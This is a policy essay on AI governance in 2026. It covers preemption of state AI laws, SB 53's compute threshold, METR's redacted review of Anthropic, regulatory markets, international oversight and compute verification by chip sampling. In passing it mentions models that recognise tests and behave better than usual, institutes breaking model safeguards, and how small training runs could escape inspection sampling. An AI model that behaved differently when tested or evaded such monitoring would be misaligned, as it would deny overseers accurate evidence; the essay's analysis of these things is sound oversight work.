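| November 2025 | Similar language, which party leaders hoped to attach to another bill | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
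| December 2025 | An order from President Trump telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | The order cannot override a state law by itself |
| June 2026 | A draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Not passed by mid-September 2026 |

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, covers the second attempt. The fourth, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has support from both parties (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also give the federal government a requirement to enforce, since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats,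 labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the three-year freeze on state laws as covering those related to AI development, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate.

Congress has since come under more pressure to act. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but warned that regulation might take a long time.

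Supporters of preemption argue, reasonably in general, that a company cannot follow fifty different laws for one model, but this is a weak objection to the California and New York laws because New York deliberately copied much of California's. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting, so that companies need not report the same incident twice. California has itself used preemption in SB 53, which forbids the state's cities and counties to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Berkeley therefore could not do for AI what Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for genetic engineering in 1976.

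### How a fixed number ages

SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other important modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards, for instance for solving a problem correctly. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The text does not mention the computation used to run the finished model, or to train a larger model whose answers a developer uses to teach a smaller one.

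The case for such a threshold is that more computation has generally meant more capability, and therefore more potential for harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators were using the measure to identify models of potential concern. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use, but not what the model will be able to do.

But developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need

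10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

operations after t years. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It falls to 10²⁵, a tenth of the threshold, when 6ᵗ = 10, which happens after about 1.3 years, or 15 months. The estimate is uncertain, and if efficiency only tripled each year, the same fall would take 25 months. Either way, models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2025 will soon be possible well below the number they chose.

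This appears to have already begun with Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers roughly what the law counts. Those models would therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, and the duties to publish a framework, report on a release and disclose incidents would not apply to them. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful developer could stop publishing them.

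Kaplan wrote "most", so some of Anthropic's models probably exceeded the threshold, and the company would still be a frontier developer. But a rival that trained only efficient models might escape the law completely. Newsom's warning about smaller models has held up better than the threshold in the law he signed. Legislators foresaw the problem and wrote in the law's introduction that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

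Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of these will be ordinary by then, and their developers would be writing reports that nobody has time to read. The threshold could instead move with the technology, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but models would become exempt as larger ones were built, without having become any less dangerous.

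Regulators could also measure ability more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan finds the measure useful for research, and published Anthropic's figures, but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Testing the finished model for dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but a company would not know whether the law applied until it had paid for the training. I think a law should use a low compute threshold to decide whose models to test, and capability tests to decide who has the heavier duties.

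### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Even where a disclosure law applies, the most important information may be too sensitive to publish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check its safety measures.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data about training, and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try out the unreleased models itself.

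Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. An analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but equally plausible assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI but called this estimate subjective.

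Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in general terms which ones mattered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than they should.

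Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it complicates the safety case for transparency. Publishing evidence that AI research is accelerating makes the problem worse if competitors can learn from it how to speed up their own research. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains a particular deletion.

The assessment also shows how a company can give an incomplete picture without lying. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated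 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be allowed. Developers may also redact their publications to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe the kind of information removed and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require any official to read it.

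Chemical weapons inspectors handle similar secrets by reading them under strict confidentiality and publishing only their conclusions. METR's arrangement worked in much the same way but was voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by giving evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could learn a great deal, but they can work only at companies that invite them, and the companies that most need inspecting are unlikely to invite them.

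### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their solution is to have governments decide what regulation should achieve and let private firms compete to achieve it. For self-driving cars, it could work like this:

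1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Every maker of self-driving cars has to hire a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and switch to another.
4. The regulator writes the technical requirements, monitors the cars and penalises makers that fall short.
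5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

A private regulator can pay the salaries that AI specialists command, which few public agencies can. It also has a commercial reason to invent better monitoring methods, such as software that detects dangerous behaviour with less disruption to the client. It could revise its technical requirements in weeks without changing the outcome that elected politicians had chosen.

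Some legislators have taken up parts of the idea. The original version of SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. The bill did not become law that year. The federal draft of June 2026 includes the audits, but it had not passed by mid-September either. Neither proposal goes as far as Hadfield and Clark's, which would require every company in a regulated field to hire a licensed regulator.

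Competition can also reward leniency, because the company under inspection chooses its inspector. Suppose a lenient regulator wins an extra $10 million of business, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 20%. The government therefore has to catch bad regulators fairly often, which is difficult when their job is to prevent rare disasters, because even a bad regulator may go years without one.

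For example, a government might require that each developer have no more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance that five developers all get through five years without one is still

0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%

and it would be 98% if they met the target. A clean record therefore says little about whether the regulators are any good. Car accidents are common enough to count, but for catastrophic risks the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

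### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a government relies on private inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let qualified people outside the agency certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these people itself, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them from its own employees and managed them. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 in Boeing's certification unit. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

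The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high, and the software relied on only one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

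A congressional investigation found that 39% of the certification staff who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure. The MAX flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash, so a government that judged Boeing's checkers by accidents alone would have rated them highly throughout that time.

Defenders of regulatory markets can fairly answer that Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing, while a licensed regulator would be a separate firm with other clients and a licence it could lose. Delegation also has a good record overall, since flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA used it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system in 2020, but gave the FAA a say in choosing the checkers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

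Separate, licensed firms have failed too. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators recognised a few credit rating agencies, which competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated. A government inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating by Moody's, one of the agencies, in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies were legally independent of the banks but depended on them for business, as AI inspectors would depend on AI companies.

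Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested a remedy for this conflict of interest. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

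A government could assign AI inspectors in the same way and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test for dangerous capabilities is harder than measuring smoke again, but it would let the government check inspectors' work without waiting for a catastrophe. Assigning inspectors would remove part of Hadfield and Clark's market, since companies could no longer choose the inspector with the best methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a substitute for that competition, which is to pay inspectors more for accurate results, as it did with auditors in its second year.

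## International oversight of AI

As of December 2026, no international body has the right to inspect an AI company. Governments can draw on two scientific assessments, a network of national testing institutes, and a growing number of declarations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI legally binds states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and democracy and provides no inspectors. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an arrangement without those two governments leaves out most of the models it should oversee.

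### Shared evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese. All members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

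The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Collingridge described the same problem in 1980, but the panel adds causes specific to AI. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A model may have memorised the answers to a test, or may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Many standard tests are also now so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

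The panel considers the dilemma serious but solvable. It recommends tests in realistic simulated environments, methods for looking inside a model, and monitoring after release. Most of this requires the developer's help. For example, software that judges a model's honesty from its internal activity needs access that outsiders rarely get.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also uses the phrase "evidence dilemma", but gives more weight to the risk that governments will act too early and entrench measures that don't work.

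| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 2023 |
| Authors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | A writing team of over 30 people under Bengio |
| Role of governments | Voted on the membership | Over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback |
| Subject | Benefits and harms of AI, including jobs, languages and human rights | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
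| Administration | United Nations | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec |

Neither the UN panel nor the group behind the safety report recommends policies. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other panel members advised on the report, so agreement between the two groups only weakly confirms their findings.

Reports on AI go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The UN panel plans to issue updates and short briefs between its main reports, which should help. But unlike the ozone treaty's panels, neither the UN panel nor Bengio's group has a formal role in changing binding rules.

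### Testing by national institutes

Government testing institutes reduce reliance on AI companies' own test results. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The latest British budget adds £500 million, which must cover testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

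The institute tests whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether their safeguards hold. Several leading companies have voluntarily given it models before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed over seven hours to break one model's safeguards, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. If a company gets such results before launch, it can fix the weakness, and the government gets some warning of the risks.

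No British law obliges a company to cooperate with the institute, which cannot delay a release or impose a fine. If a company refuses, the institute can test the model as any customer would, but only after its release, when the public is already using it. Staff then cannot switch off the safeguards to measure the model's underlying abilities, and they never see models that the company keeps for its own use. *Time* reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launching the model. Google had broken no law, but sixty British politicians signed a letter of protest.

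The EU's AI Office has legal power that the British institute lacks, but it has far fewer people to test models. A company may have to deal with both bodies or neither, depending on where it sells.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. That could matter a good deal, since the United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess a frontier model themselves. The institute and its counterparts abroad also compare methods through an international network, whose ten founding members in 2024 included the United States but not China. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a letter in which the British institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on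 more powerful systems.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

| | Who has joined | Legal force | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine or ten companies | None | Whether companies publish risks and test results |
| US–China statements, November | The two presidents, in separate accounts | None | Almost nothing |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Depends on standards still to come |
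| UN framework, wanted by late 2027 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Guterres wants common methods and independent oversight |

The Paris Call, which President Macron of France organised, is the most detailed agreement. The developers that signed promise to disclose what their models can do and their known risks, and to be able to shut down any model within their control, even during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that a reluctant company could use to limit or refuse evaluation. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

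The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and notes that others can still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits one company, Sakana AI. Both versions call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch version includes verification.

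*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China stayed out of the agreement, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The signatories set no common limit on risk, so a company could disclose a serious danger in a model and still release it without breaking any commitment it made in Paris.

The US–China statements involve the right countries but contain very little. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The Chinese account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement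 from the talks. In 2024, President Biden and Xi did put a narrower promise in both governments' written accounts, which said that humans, not AI, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

"Human control" would be hard to verify even if a treaty required it. An officer who approves a target every twenty seconds because a computer suggested it is formally in control, but an inspector who later examined the computer could not tell how much thought the officer had given each target.

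Burnham hopes to agree on the Manchester Compact while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and AI to stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. The G20 includes both, an advantage over Paris, but G20 agreements are not binding, as with the Carolina Principles.

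On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should also agree on common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

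Poorer countries want something in return for helping to oversee AI, as they did in the nuclear and ozone treaties. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Without some such benefit, a government with no AI industry has little reason to assign its few officials to overseeing the industries of other countries.

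### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons give some idea of how long a universal agreement might take. These weapons can choose and attack a target without further human action. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss them. The members decide by consensus, and by 2019 they had produced only eleven non-binding guiding principles.

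On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Even if the experts finish on time, the text will arrive about 15 years after the talks began, and a treaty would still need ratification. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty three days after the Geneva decision.

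Most governments were not the obstacle. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on these weapons. But suppose 120 governments must all accept a proposal and each has a 98% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is

0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 9%

With nine governments it would be 83%. The odds are usually better than this because real governments bargain and many will not stand alone against everyone else, although the few willing to do so tend to be the ones with the weapons.

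During the delay, armies began using AI to help select targets in wars, and governments that might have agreed to forgo an untested weapon in 2014 invested in it. But thirteen years of talks kept the United States, Russia and China in the negotiations, and a text they accept would cover many of the most capable armed forces.

### Everyone, or whoever is willing?

Willing governments can negotiate a ban without waiting for consensus, but some may leave it when an outsider threatens them. Canada was frustrated with consensus in the same Geneva convention, so in October 1996 it invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on landmines. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 governments signed one. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still made the weapon disreputable, and trade in landmines almost stopped. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew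 after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they faced a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

The case for waiting is stronger for AI than for landmines. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. If every other country agreed to limit training, their agreement would cover at most 10% of that computing power. It could even make matters worse by moving researchers and investment to the United States and China, which would not be bound by it. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. These countries have little reason to respect rules that a dozen others wrote.

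Small groups of countries can have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Countries that control these steps in production could in principle require buyers to meet safety standards, somewhat as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade with countries outside it. They would risk retaliation, and so far governments have used these controls mainly to slow down rivals.

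Agreements on testing and incident reports work with few members. Nine governments that share what they learn about a dangerous model are safer for it, whether or not the United States and China take part. Limits on training need both countries from the start, because otherwise each would be slowing down alone. Guterres made much the same point in September, when he warned that voluntary pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

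### An inspectorate for AI

In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission made a similar but more cautious proposal in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The signatories include Germany, Singapore, Kenya and Canada, but not the United States or China.

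The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is flawed because nuclear inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the states leading in AI. It would also need something it could count, as the IAEA counts nuclear material.

| | What inspectors could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, location | Smuggling, and chips sold before any agreement |
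| Data centres | Power use, heat, satellite images, visits | A building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing |
| Training runs | Records from the chips, repeated calculations | Developers' secrets, and ever smaller runs |
| Model weights | Copies that developers declare | Perfect copies that leave no trace |

Training a large model is hard to hide. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 30,000 chips, the run takes

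10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or 96 days. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town of some 35,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity companies would notice.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need more than a view of the roof. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. In outline:

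1. Every AI chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which run each fingerprint came from. Inspectors repeat small parts of the calculation to confirm that the record is genuine.

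Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a country has a million registered chips and 30,000 of them are busy with a secret run, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is far above the one-half needed to deter cheating in the example of two rivals. But the calculation assumes that the fingerprints are impossible to fake and that the inspectors know about every chip, and neither is true today. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Those 140,000 chips would be enough for four runs of this size at once.

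Better training methods weaken the system further. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then after two years training the same model would take 1/36 as many operations, or about 830 chips running for 96 days. These chips would fit in an ordinary office building and draw a little over one megawatt. Inspectors who sampled 100 registered chips would then detect the run only 8% of the time. They could restore the chance to one half by sampling about 830 registered chips instead, but they still could not detect unregistered chips this way.

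A trained AI model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive or can be sent over a fast office connection in just over two hours. Nuclear accounting depends on stolen uranium being missing from the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The thief can also retrain the copy slightly so that its fingerprint no longer matches the original's.

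Some companies deliberately publish their models' weights. The United Nations panel notes that these developers cannot monitor how people use their models or step in to prevent misuse, and that others can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledge this risk while praising the benefits of open models for research. An inspectorate could do little about a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it could still monitor the large data centres needed to run thousands of copies at once.

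Inspection would also expose secrets, because records of a training run reveal how to train a good model. Anthropic has withheld such information from the public because competitors could use it. To protect these secrets, inspectors might repeat calculations in a sealed facility that the United States and China jointly control, and report only whether a run was allowed. But both countries would have to trust the facility's hardware, and each has spent years learning to plant flaws in the other country's hardware.

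### Safety talks and competition law

Companies could agree on some precautions without waiting for governments, but American competition law limits what they may promise one another. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

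The law behind such suits, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. To customers, rivals who all delay their next product look much like a cartel, because people keep paying the same price for an older model. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress.

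The companies have good answers to the subscribers' claim, though. A public call for everyone to slow down is not in itself an agreement to do so, and the subscribers will need evidence of one. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, who have urged a slowdown, with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to continue at full speed.

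Even a weak antitrust suit can make lawyers cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts have reason to be wary of an exemption, because it would benefit the market leaders, and a joint slowdown would give those companies more time to earn money from the models they already sell.

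Altman and Amodei may both be right, about different kinds of cooperation. Companies that warn each other about a stolen model or a new way around their safeguards are not restricting what anyone can buy, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The alerts between AI companies that the Paris signatories want to develop would probably be legal on similar grounds. An agreement to cap the size of training runs or postpone releases carries much more legal risk, but would also do the most to slow a race. The companies could avoid that risk if a government ordered the limit, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but an American order would not bind their competitors in China.
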